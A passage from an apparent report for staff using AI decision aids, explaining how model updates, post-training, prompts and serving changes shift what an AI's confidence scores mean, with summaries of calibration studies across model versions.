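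Calibration measured on past conflicts can be misleading because the model's training text may have included the outcomes. In that case, a good calibration figure reflects memory and will not hold for future events. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) avoids this problem by using a conflict that began after the training of all the models it examines. A staff that wants a calibration figure for its own region also needs cases whose outcomes could not have been in the training text, and in a new deployment it may take months to collect enough of them.

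## Why does a model update change what a confidence score means?

A model update can change what a score of 0.9 means even if a staff section stays in one region, asks the same kinds of question and faces the same base rates. In the definition's notation, $v$ has changed while $D$ has stayed the same. A model version consists of the weights (the billions of numbers learned in training), the instructions that go with every question, the settings, and the software that runs the model. A change to any of them can move the scores, the accuracy or both. The scores stay calibrated only if they move together with the accuracy, and an ordinary update does not ensure this.

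### What can change

New weights are the most obvious change. When a vendor trains a new model from scratch, the answers, their accuracy and every kind of confidence score change at once. But a model is trained in stages. In pre-training, the long first stage, it learns to predict text, and the later stages, called post-training, turn it into an assistant. If a vendor redoes only the post-training, the new version may retain much of the old one's factual knowledge but attach very different scores to its answers.

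Instructions can change what a confidence score means even when the weights stay fixed. Kim and Kang showed this for token probabilities, and Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, found a smaller effect on verbalised confidence. On six unfamiliar datasets, a model with 7 billion parameters had an ECE of 0.39 when the prompt told it to analyse its uncertainty before stating a score, and 0.46 when the prompt did not. Even an unchanged prompt may affect a model differently after an update. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6.2, released in November 2026, changed how one of the company's interfaces handles the field for top-level instructions.

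A setting called reasoning effort controls how much a reasoning model writes out before it answers. If the integrator's request omits the setting, the vendor's default applies. OpenAI's default for GPT-5.6 is medium. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, advises developers to keep their old effort setting when they switch models. Developers who used "none" can't do this with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, which don't offer that setting, so they have to move to "low".

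More reasoning can change accuracy and confidence by different amounts. Mei and colleagues (2025), cited by Damani and colleagues, found that reasoning models can become more overconfident as they reason more deeply. Once a model has reached an answer in its reasoning, it also assigns probabilities close to 1 to the tokens of that answer, whether or not the answer is right. In one of Damani and colleagues' experiments, a score computed from the answer's token probabilities had an ECE of 0.36 for a model that was right 63% of the time.

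A vendor can also change how it runs the model. Storing the weights with fewer digits saves memory and money, and new serving software may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. Both changes slightly shift each token's probability. Suppose a model has written "0." and gives 9 a 51% chance of being the next digit and 8 a 49% chance. If the aid always takes the most likely digit, a shift of two percentage points from 9 to 8 changes the score from 0.9 to 0.8. An average over the possible digits, weighted by their probabilities, would move by only 0.002. Small shifts can matter more when the model reasons at length, because one different word early on can lead to a different answer.

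A model's version also includes the software that prepares its input. On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault in image encoding, the step that converts a picture into numbers for the model. The fault had degraded both models' understanding of images. OpenAI kept the models' names the same and recommended that customers who send images rerun their evaluations. An aid that used either model to read photographed police reports would probably have become more accurate, but its users would have had to test it to learn whether its confidence scores had risen to match.

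A new version can also remove what an integrator needs to compute a score. GPT-6 Astra returns no log-probabilities and doesn't let users set the sampling temperature, which controls the randomness in the choice of tokens. Agreement across samples depends on the temperature, so seven matching answers in ten may not mean the same thing if the integrator can no longer sample at the old setting. According to OpenAI's guide, requests to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can include log-probabilities only with reasoning turned off. The score then describes an answer given without reasoning, which may be worse.

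### Dated versions and moving names

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page describes snapshots as a way to "lock in a specific version of the model" so that its performance and behaviour stay consistent. Many snapshot names include a date. For example, `gpt-5-2025-08-07` is the version of GPT-5 from August 7, 2025. An alias is a name that the vendor can switch from one version to another.

OpenAI's `chat-latest` alias points to a model that ChatGPT currently uses, and it is meant to change over time. OpenAI updated it on June 24, August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026, so a decision aid built on it would have had four updates in five months without any change to its own code. OpenAI recommends its numbered models for production use instead.

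But the numbered names have become less informative. OpenAI lists dated versions of GPT-5.5 and several earlier models, but it lists the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models under undated names. The GPT-6 Astra page shows only one snapshot, which has the same undated name as the model. That name may well refer to fixed weights, but the image fix changed how two models performed under undated names. A customer who recorded only `gpt-6-sol` therefore cannot tell from the name whether an answer came before or after the fix.

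Dated versions are also retired eventually. OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets a minimum notice period of six months for generally available models and three months for specialised variants. Notice for a preview can be as short as two weeks, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. On June 11, 2026, OpenAI told developers that `gpt-5-2025-08-07` would shut down on December 11, sixteen months after the date in its name. OpenAI recommends GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement for both that model and o3, an older reasoning model. Two aids, one using each old model, could therefore end up on the same new one, with no reason to think that either aid's separately tested acceptance threshold suits it.

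Some customers may be able to keep a model after its shutdown by buying dedicated capacity, and a military buyer could try to negotiate this in advance. An organisation that runs an open model on its own servers can keep the weights as long as it likes, but it still has to control the prompt and the serving software.

When a vendor announces a model's retirement, staff know the date and usually have some months to test the successor, but they may get no warning if the vendor changes the model without renaming it. The image fix appeared in a changelog, which an integrator might read but a staff officer almost certainly won't. If the vendor announces nothing, users can find the change only by testing for it.

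### Why post-training moves calibration

Pre-training directly encourages accurate probabilities. The model's loss on each token is $-\log$ of the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a token follows a certain context with true frequency $p$, and the model gives it probability $q$. The expected loss from predicting whether that token comes next is

$$-p \log q - (1 - p)\log(1 - q),$$

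which is lowest when $q = p$. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule, and the Brier score is another example.

Learning to predict the next token well also seems to make a model somewhat calibrated about whether its answers are correct, although these are different tasks. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) predicts from theory that models with only pre-training will be calibrated over the meanings of their answers, as long as they answer without reasoning first. In its experiments, even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated.

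Post-training often has a different objective. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare replies, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the vendor trains the language model to write replies that the second model rates highly. This objective doesn't require the language model's probabilities to match any frequency.

The best-known measurement of this effect is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which contains two reliability diagrams for the same subset of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The confidence scores came from the log-probabilities that the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D. After pre-training, GPT-4 was highly calibrated, meaning that its confidence generally matched its chance of being right. It was significantly less calibrated after post-training.

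Further training can make a token probability overstate the chance that an answer is right. Suppose a pre-trained model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%, and these are the true chances that each is right. Further training then gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model writes A with probability $a$, its expected reward is $0.6a + 0.4(1 - a)$, which is highest when it always writes A ($a = 1$). Training therefore pushes the token probability of A to 1, although A is right only 60% of the time.

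Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which stops this process partway. If $\pi_0$ is the original probability of an answer, $r$ its expected reward and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty, the best new probability is proportional to $\pi_0\, e^{r/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the probability of A rises from 60% to 92%. RLHF rewards predicted preference rather than correctness, but it concentrates probability on highly rated answers in the same way. A later version trained with a different $\beta$, or for longer, would give a different probability even if the model's knowledge had not changed.

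*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* tested this explanation on three models from one lineage. The first, Mistral-7B, had only pre-training. The second also had supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to imitate example replies while still minimising a proper scoring rule. The third had both, followed by direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies and doesn't minimise a proper scoring rule. The third model was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. The miscalibration appeared at the stage where the theory predicts it, although results from one lineage of small, old models can't establish a general law.

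Post-training can also improve calibration. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) compared small image-and-text models before and after fine-tuning, and found that calibration improved on more datasets than it worsened. So a buyer who learns that a vendor has redone the post-training should expect the scores to change, but can't infer the direction.

### What the reward does to verbalised confidence

Reasoning models usually go through a further kind of reinforcement learning, in which a program checks the final answer and pays 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let $p$ now be the chance that the answer is right and $q$ the model's verbalised confidence. The expected reward is

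$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p \times 1 + (1 - p) \times 0 = p.$$

The reward does not depend on the stated confidence $q$. A model with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.6 on average whether it states 60% or 100%, so it gains nothing by reporting doubt. The reward also favours guessing, because "I don't know" earns 0 and a guess earns $p$ on average. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, citing Kalai and colleagues (2025), make the same point about benchmarks, most of which give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer.

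Damani and colleagues subtract a Brier term from the reward. With $C$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward becomes $R = C - (q - C)^2$, and its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - \bigl[p(1 - q)^2 + (1 - p)q^2\bigr] = p^2 - (q - p)^2.$$

For any given answer, the expected score is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals $p$, the chance that the answer is right. If that chance is 60%, the expected score is 0.36 for stating 60% and only 0.20 for stating 100%. The model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right, because the highest expected score, $p^2$, grows with $p$.

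With the Brier term alone, a model could avoid any penalty by giving answers that are certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Adding the reward for correctness solves that problem because the Brier penalty can never exceed 1. If log loss replaced the Brier term, the problem would remain, since a calibrated answer with an even chance of being right would receive an average reward of $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$, less than the zero for a deliberately wrong answer.

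To test the method, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset that supplies paragraphs with each question. They removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other datasets.

| | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other datasets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
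|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

With the ordinary reward, the ECE equals the error rate in both settings (37% and 46%), and the AUROC is at chance. A model that stated 100% confidence in every answer would produce the same figures. The derivation shows only that the reward does not depend on $q$, but in this experiment the scores evidently ended up at the top of the scale.

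The Brier term removed almost all of the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point. A separate run on maths problems reduced the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, with accuracy almost unchanged. Calibration on unfamiliar questions remained a problem. A variant of the maths run, which began with fine-tuning on 500 written analyses of uncertainty, lowered the ECE on these questions from 0.25 to 0.18, but accuracy on them fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

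A vendor that adopted such a reward would improve its scores but change the effect of its customers' thresholds. With the ordinary reward, staff who accept every answer scored above 0.9 would accept nearly everything. After the update, the same rule would send many more answers back for checking. That would be a better use of the score, but a section with one hour for checking would need to know in advance.

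### Will better models be better calibrated anyway?

A falling expected calibration error (ECE) alone is weak evidence that the problem will go away as models improve, because a score stuck near the top of the scale looks better calibrated whenever accuracy rises. Training with the ordinary reward lowered the ECE on HotpotQA without making the scores any more useful for identifying errors.

*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) provides some better evidence that calibration can improve from one model to the next. It compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, using the probability each model gave to its chosen option. On questions where GPT-4's probability averaged 0.96, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability. OpenAI's finding that post-training made GPT-4's calibration worse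 compared two stages of one model, so both results can hold: a model can lose calibration in post-training and still be better calibrated than its predecessor.

But this improvement also changed what the score meant. A clinician who had learned from GPT-3.5 to distrust a score of 0.96 would have kept checking GPT-4's answers even though they rarely needed it. Even if every new version were better calibrated than the last, users would have to relearn what the scores meant after each update until the scores were accurate enough to take at face value.

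Hu and colleagues reject the idea that improvement will be automatic, relying mainly on *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025). That paper compares a model's entropy with its log loss, rather than measuring its confidence in answers. Entropy is the model's average uncertainty per token over text it generates. Log loss is its average $-\log$ probability per token on text that people wrote. A model is entropy-calibrated if the two are equal. In practice, entropy rises as the generated text gets longer, because each slightly odd token becomes part of the input for the next one.

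Cao and colleagues measured this gap in four families of models with up to about 70 billion parameters. On encyclopedia articles and stories, it hardly shrank with size, varying roughly as model size to the power of −0.13 in the newer families and 0 in the older ones. On computer code it shrank moderately, with exponents of about −0.35 and −0.2. At an exponent of −0.10, a tenfold reduction in error would take ten billion times as much data. Their explanation is that ordinary text contains so many rare items that some always appear only once in the training set, however large it is, and a model's text can go wrong when it later produces one.

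These results matter for an aid that drafts long intelligence summaries, but they provide little evidence about the confidence score attached to a short answer. A model's prose could drift over a thousand tokens even if 80% of the short answers it scored at 0.8 were still right. Cao and colleagues treat confidence in answers as a separate problem, and they mostly tested models without post-training. The instruction-tuned versions they tested had lower entropy, and in the largest models it was too low. Hu and colleagues therefore claim too much for this evidence, at least for confidence scores.

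*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* is more relevant here because it measures confidence in the meaning of an answer. It also found that model size made little difference to calibration in models with only pre-training, but the small models were already well calibrated and had little room to improve. The models that staff use have had post-training, so neither result settles what will happen to their scores.

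Vendors could settle much of this by publishing calibration figures with each release, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked for such figures in the reports on nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found none. For current models, the evidence has to come from outside tests that ask successive versions the same questions.

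## How much have scores changed from one model version to the next?

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023), the best-known early comparison between model versions, tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%, and many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become much worse.

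The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor then pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. In their own test, the March version called almost every number prime and the June version called almost every number composite. If so, both versions would score about 50% on an equal mix of primes and composites. When Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers, the March version scored 84% and the June version 51%, so the March version apparently had some skill. But most of the original drop came from testing only primes, which made a change in the model's default answer look like a collapse in ability.

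That study measured accuracy, not confidence scores, on long-obsolete models. Later work distinguishes changes in a model's default answer from changes in its ability to tell cases apart.

### The same papers under twenty models

The most detailed recent comparison comes from peer review. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Jizhou Guo (2026), who is not the Guo of the 2017 calibration paper, had twenty models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic review papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference. The models reviewed the papers in November 2026, without web access and before the conference had decided on any of them. Each model filled in the official review form, including a rating from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance). Guo's main measure is the accept share, the fraction of papers that a model rates 3 or 4.

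On the main sample of 24 papers, the accept share fell from 82% for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, to 12% for Opus 5.5, released in September. Human reviewers gave a 3 or 4 in 31% of their reviews of the same papers, so the earlier version was far more lenient than people and the later one was stricter. The share also fell for Google's models, from 79% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 8% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. OpenAI's models stayed between 0% and 29%.

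The result from the small sample of 24 papers held up on larger samples. Guo preregistered a further test on randomly drawn submissions. On 183 of them, the share of papers on the accept side fell from 62% with Opus 4.6 to 10% with Opus 5.5. Ninety-five papers moved from the accept side to the reject side, and none moved the other way.

Random variation between runs can't explain this. When Guo reran each version on the main sample, one paper crossed the line with Opus 4.6 and one with Opus 5.5. More papers crossed with the two Gemini models, five and three, but they crossed in both directions.

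The prompt doesn't explain the gap between the versions either. When the sentence saying that most submissions are not accepted was removed from the standard prompt, the accept shares were 95% for Opus 4.6 and 21% for Opus 5.5. Guo then told both versions that about 30% of submissions are accepted and that roughly the top 30% should get a 3 or 4. Opus 5.5 stayed at 12%, while Opus 4.6 rose to 92%, even further from the stated rate. A shorter system prompt, the standing instruction that the client software sends, lowered Opus 4.6 to 57% and changed none of Opus 5.5's ratings. Prompt changes moved a single version by up to 25 points, but the gap between the versions was never below 43 points. An integrator therefore can't count on correcting for a version change by describing the old model's intended scale to the new one.

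If a conference had checked every paper rated below 3 more closely, it would have checked 4 of 22 papers under Opus 4.6 and 21 of 24 under Opus 5.5.

### Finding more faults, or judging them more harshly?

A model that writes a review has to find a paper's faults and then turn them into a rating. To separate the two, Guo removed every score and recommendation from the reviews and asked both Opus versions to rate the remaining critiques, without seeing the papers. These are the accept shares on 22 papers:

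| | Rated by Opus 4.6 | Rated by Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Critiques by Opus 4.6 | 36% | 64% |
| Critiques by Opus 5.5 | 0% | 7% |

Replacing the earlier version's critiques with the later version's lowers the accept share by 36 percentage points with one scorer and 57 with the other, an average of 47. Replacing the earlier scorer with the later one, Opus 5.5, raises the accept share by 17 points on average, so Opus 5.5 scored the same critiques more leniently.

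The rest of the change comes from the gap between a model's full review and its rating of its own stripped critique. Opus 4.6 accepted 82% of the papers in its full reviews but only 36% from its own critiques, a gap of 46 points. For Opus 5.5 the gap was 7 points (14% against 7%). The smaller gap accounts for another 39 points of the fall. The three parts add up to the total fall of 68 points on these papers, apart from rounding. Across all 79 papers Guo tested this way, the critiques accounted for a fall of 35 points and the verdicts for 30, while the change of scorer added 14.

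The later critiques were longer. After GPT-6 Astra rewrote all the critiques in neutral language, those by Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. GPT-6.1 Sol checked the weaknesses against the text of 30 papers and found support for 83% of those listed by Opus 5.5 and 87% of those listed by Opus 4.6. Opus 5.5 apparently found more real faults, though some may be trivial and the check relied on another model.

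The decomposition also depends on whether the scorer is shown the paper. With the paper, Opus 5.5's accept share for the same critiques was 14 points lower than Opus 4.6's, but without it, the share was 17 points higher. Two reasonable tests of whether a new version is "stricter" may therefore give opposite answers.

### How a threshold can fail while the ranking survives

After each review, Guo asked the model to estimate the paper's percentile among all submissions. For every Opus version, a single cut-off on this scale separates the papers rated 3 from those rated 2, although Guo never asked for a cut-off.

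| | Accept share | Median percentile | Cut-off for a 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 82% | 55 | 42.5 |
| Opus 4.7 | 46% | 55 | 55.5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 54% | 62 | 58.5 |
| Opus 5 | 17% | 51 | 58.5 |
| Opus 5.5 | 12% | 45 | 52.5 |

Opus 4.7 gave the papers the same median percentile as Opus 4.6, but its cut-off was 13 points higher, and the share of papers accepted fell by 36 percentage points. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5, the median fell by ten points and the cut-off rose by ten, so the typical paper went from 12.5 points above the cut-off to 7.5 below it. Because most papers were close to the cut-off, these moderate shifts reversed most of the verdicts. Between the Gemini versions, the cut-off barely changed (60.5 to 62.5), and the share accepted fell because the median percentile dropped from 75 to 56.5.

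Model versions can accept different shares of papers even when they agree about which papers are better. On 57 further papers, the percentiles from Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 had a rank correlation of 0.73, while their accept shares differed by 44 points. Rank correlation compares only the order of two lists, and is 1 when the order is identical and about 0 when the lists are unrelated. If a new version lowered every paper by ten percentile points, the correlation would be 1, but every paper that had been less than ten points above a fixed threshold would fall below it.

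The correlation of 0.73 between versions is lower than the 0.87 to 0.94 between two runs of the same Opus version, so the update did reorder some papers. When Guo selected each version's top 30% by its own percentiles, the two lists of 17 papers had about 12 in common. The versions agreed on whether to select 46.5 of the 56 papers (averaged over ways of breaking ties), compared with 32 when selection used raw ratings, which is the number expected by chance. This greater agreement between the versions did not bring either one measurably closer to the human reviewers.

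Such an update would affect a staff section that spends its hour on the lowest-scored answers much less than one that accepts everything above a fixed score. But an update can also change how answers rank. GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna both accepted none of the papers, so comparing their acceptance rates would have shown no change, yet their percentiles correlated at only 0.10. Some of that difference in ranking will be noise, because there were so few papers.

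The size of the change also depended on the test papers. The gap between the two Opus versions was 68 points on the main sample but 14 on a set of 21 papers that the previous year's conference had already decided and that neither version flagged as recognised. Opus 4.6 accepted all 11 of the decided papers it did flag as recognised, compared with about 5 expected from its decisions on similar papers. Old cases with known outcomes are the easiest for staff to collect, but here they would have badly understated the change on the main sample.

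### Newer versions are not always harsher

In Guo's results, six of eleven steps from one generation to the next lowered the accept share by 25 to 71 points, and none raised it by more than 12. This might suggest that every update moves scores in the same direction, which would let staff adjust in advance.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested the rule and rejected it. They used open models, whose weights they could hold fixed, and had each version rate the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 was slightly stricter than Gemma 3 on the main pool, but the difference could have been due to chance. Mistral-Small 3.2 was more lenient on average than 3.1. They also tested two pairs of models through vendors' interfaces. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, and DeepSeek's "pro"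 model was more lenient than its "flash" model, although the DeepSeek models differ more in tier than in version. Guo cites an audit of essay scoring that found shifts in severity in all five of its version comparisons.

Zhang and Yang model a rating as

$$s_v(x) = g_v\bigl(w_v^{\top} z(x) + b_v\bigr),$$

where $z(x)$ is a list of judgements about proposal $x$ (its soundness, evidence, novelty and so on), $w_v$ is the weight that version $v$ gives to each, $b_v$ is its general leniency, and $g_v$ converts the total into a rating. If only $b_v$ changes, the ratings move together and the order of the proposals stays the same. If $w_v$ changes, some proposals change places. If $g_v$ becomes nearly flat, different proposals get the same rating.

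The Qwen update mostly changed the model's leniency. Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on proposals that human reviewers had rated poorly and 0.43 standard deviations more lenient on those they had rated highly. These changes largely cancelled out, so a team that compared only average scores would have seen little difference.

Mistral's ratings became less varied after the update, with version 3.2 giving the same rating to 93% of the 300 proposals. Selecting the top 30% means choosing 90 proposals, but only about 21 had any other rating, so at least 69 of the 90 had to come from the tied group. The selected set changed by 59% between versions, but rerunning a single version also changes the set. Zhang and Yang estimate that the update added 14 percentage points to the turnover expected from reruns, compared with 35 for Gemma. The tie is stronger evidence than the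 turnover that Mistral's ratings were no longer useful for selecting proposals.

A staff officer who judged the Mistral update by whether the explanations still made sense would probably not have noticed that the ratings had become less spread out. Version 3.2 still wrote a specific justification for each proposal, and when Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones. Paraphrasing the prompt restored part of the spread in its ratings. On 48 code reviews, it easily told good work from bad.

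### What carries over from ratings to confidence scores

The main results of Guo and of Zhang and Yang concern ratings, and the definition of calibration doesn't apply to these because a rating such as 3 is neither right nor wrong. Guo also asked each model for the probability that ICLR would accept the paper. Those forecasts can't be scored until ICLR announces its decisions on December 16, 2026.

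The threshold problem applies fully to confidence scores, since it can arise whenever a new version shifts the scores and the cut-off stays fixed. Crowded scores are a problem here too. The twenty models in Guo's main sample gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, so a small change in judgement could change many papers' scores at once. Verbalised confidence tends to cluster on a few round numbers. If half of an aid's answers have a score of exactly 0.9, a slight change could move them all across an acceptance threshold.

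A fall of 70 points in the accept share does not tell us how far the accuracy behind a confidence score of 0.9 will move. A confidence score is meant to match the observed accuracy, but no fact determines how strict a reviewer should be, and a vendor can change a model's strictness without making it better or worse at anything.

To measure calibration, a study has to compare stated probabilities with known answers. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, did this as part of a larger experiment. On 2,700 examples with human labels, several generations of models judged whether a text was faithful to its source and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. Hsiao tried a plain prompt and a fuller one with a warning that the model had been overconfident in the past and an instruction to argue both sides before deciding. Accuracy in this table is the average of the accuracy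 on faithful and unfaithful texts, and the ECE uses bins with equal numbers of answers.

| | Plain prompt: accuracy | ECE | Fuller prompt: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 0.080 | 80.2% | 0.041 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.7% | 0.112 | 79.3% | 0.044 |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.4% | 0.097 | 83.0% | 0.076 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.3% | 0.127 | 81.9% | 0.091 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 81.3% | 0.084 | 80.1% | 0.059 |
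| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.9% | 0.091 | 82.0% | 0.033 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.5% | 0.102 | 82.7% | 0.081 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.7% | 0.177 | 78.0% | 0.135 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.3% | 0.131 | 83.0% | 0.112 |

The changes between neighbouring versions are much smaller than the swings in peer review, and none moves the ECE by more than five percentage points. But the ECE can rise even when accuracy improves. With the fuller prompt, moving from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4 raised accuracy by 2.6 points and doubled the ECE, and moving from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 raised accuracy slightly while the ECE more than doubled. The Gemini update improved both. A buyer who checked only accuracy would have missed the worse calibration in the GPT and Sonnet updates.

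### The better signal and the better prompt also change

Hsiao emphasizes which method to use. The fuller prompt lowered the calibration error of every model in the table. It also lowered the older generation's accuracy by an average of 1.8 points, but raised the newer generation's by 0.7. An integrator who tested the prompt on GPT-4.1 and rejected it for the lost accuracy would have been right at the time, but keeping that decision after the update would have been a mistake.

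Whether log-probabilities or verbalised confidence worked better also changed between model versions. Hsiao compared them on four GPT models, using news summaries that experts had rated for consistency, coherence and relevance. The goal was for the scores to agree with the experts even on qualities the experts disagreed about. Log-probabilities did better in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, while verbalised confidence did better in GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The study tested only ratings, on three qualities and one vendor's models, so it doesn't establish that verbalised confidence is now better calibrated in general. The result is consistent with the disagreement among earlier studies, which had tested different models.

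Hsiao could make this comparison only for GPT models, since Claude and the newer Gemini models don't return log-probabilities. In the main text, Hsiao lists 3.1 Pro as the first Gemini model without them, but the appendix lists 3.0 Pro. Hsiao also reports that the maximum number of alternative tokens OpenAI's models return fell from 20 in GPT-4.1 to 5 in GPT-5.2. A score averaged over many possible tokens may therefore change even if the model's probabilities stay the same.

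### Successive versions on Humanity's Last Exam

The longest public record of calibration across versions comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions with short, checkable answers. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the paper that introduced it, reports verbalised confidence and a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error,

$$\mathrm{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}.$$

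Squaring gives large gaps extra weight, so the RMS error is never smaller than the ECE over the same bins. Average confidence and overall accuracy also cannot differ by more than the RMS error, so average confidence is at most accuracy plus that error.

| | Accuracy | RMS calibration error | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | 88 points | about 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 points | about 94% |
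| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 points | about 96% |
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 points | about 92% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 points | about 91% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 points | about 75% |

The figures for Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and o1 are from the paper. The August 2025 version of Scale AI's leaderboard, *Humanity's Last Exam*, lists the errors of 72 and 50 beside accuracies of 21.64% and 25.32%. The first accuracy matches the one given for Gemini 2.5 Pro in a web article, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2026), and the second matches the one given for GPT-5 in the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026). The Gemini 3.1 figures come from a copy of the Wikipedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam*.

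Across the three Gemini models, calibration error fell by 38 points while accuracy rose by 41. The figures would be almost the same if all three models had stated about 95% confidence in every answer. The published figures can't prove that this happened, but they give no evidence that later versions became better at assigning lower confidence to wrong answers. If confidence did stay near 95%, an answer marked 95% was right about one time in twenty under Gemini 1.5 Pro and nearly one time in two under Gemini 3.1 Pro.

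GPT-5 is different because its stated confidence probably fell. Its calibration error was 33 percentage points lower than o1's, but its accuracy was only 17 points higher, so better accuracy alone would not explain the improvement. Its average confidence can't have been much above 75%.

An update can also make calibration worse, even when accuracy improves. On the questions without images, DeepSeek-R1 had an accuracy of 8.5% and a calibration error of 73 points. An earlier copy of the Wikipedia entry gives 14.0% and 78 points for the updated model, DeepSeek-R1-0528.

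In the newest figures, from Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the leading entry has an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39 points. Two entries just below it have nearly equal accuracy, 46.50% and 46.44%, but calibration errors of 20 and 51 points. Average confidence is at most about 67% for the first and could be as high as 97% for the second. If a vendor replaced one with the other, customers who tracked only accuracy would see almost no change. The entry for Claude Sonnet 5.5, marked as new, has an accuracy of 46.12% and no calibration error.

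These errors are much larger than a staff should expect on ordinary questions. The organisers kept only questions that the leading models of the time had failed to answer, and even a perfectly calibrated model looks overconfident on questions chosen because it got them wrong. They didn't filter the questions against later models, so part of the improvement since 2025 may come from how they selected the questions. Some answers in the key are also wrong. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and each wrong answer can make a model look overconfident even when its 95% score was justified.

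### An old predictor and a new agent

Some confidence scores come from a separate program that monitors the model. If the vendor replaces the model but not the program, the scores may no longer fit. YanZe Cao (2026), who is not the Cao of the entropy paper, tested this in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*. The test used coding agents, which are models that work through a programming task in many steps. A predictor uses the record of an unfinished run to estimate the probabilities that it will succeed and that it will fail. Once either estimate reaches 0.95, the user can stop the run and save the cost of the remaining steps. Like a confidence score, each estimate can be checked against what later happens.

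Cao trained a predictor of success on runs from nine models and applied it unchanged to a tenth, repeating this for each of the ten models. The data covered 4,989 runs on 500 tasks. Overall, the scores for predicted successes averaged 0.966, which was only 0.019 too high. But only 78% of the gpt-5-mini runs predicted to succeed did so. A user who stopped that agent's runs at a score of 0.95, expecting at most one error in twenty, would have had more than one in five.

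Predictions of failure were too confident by 0.106 overall. Much of that gap arose because agents differ in how often they succeed. When Cao adjusted the odds for each new agent's success rate, using the same formula as for the quiet sector, the gap fell to 0.042. That adjustment used the agent's actual results, which a user wouldn't have on the first day.

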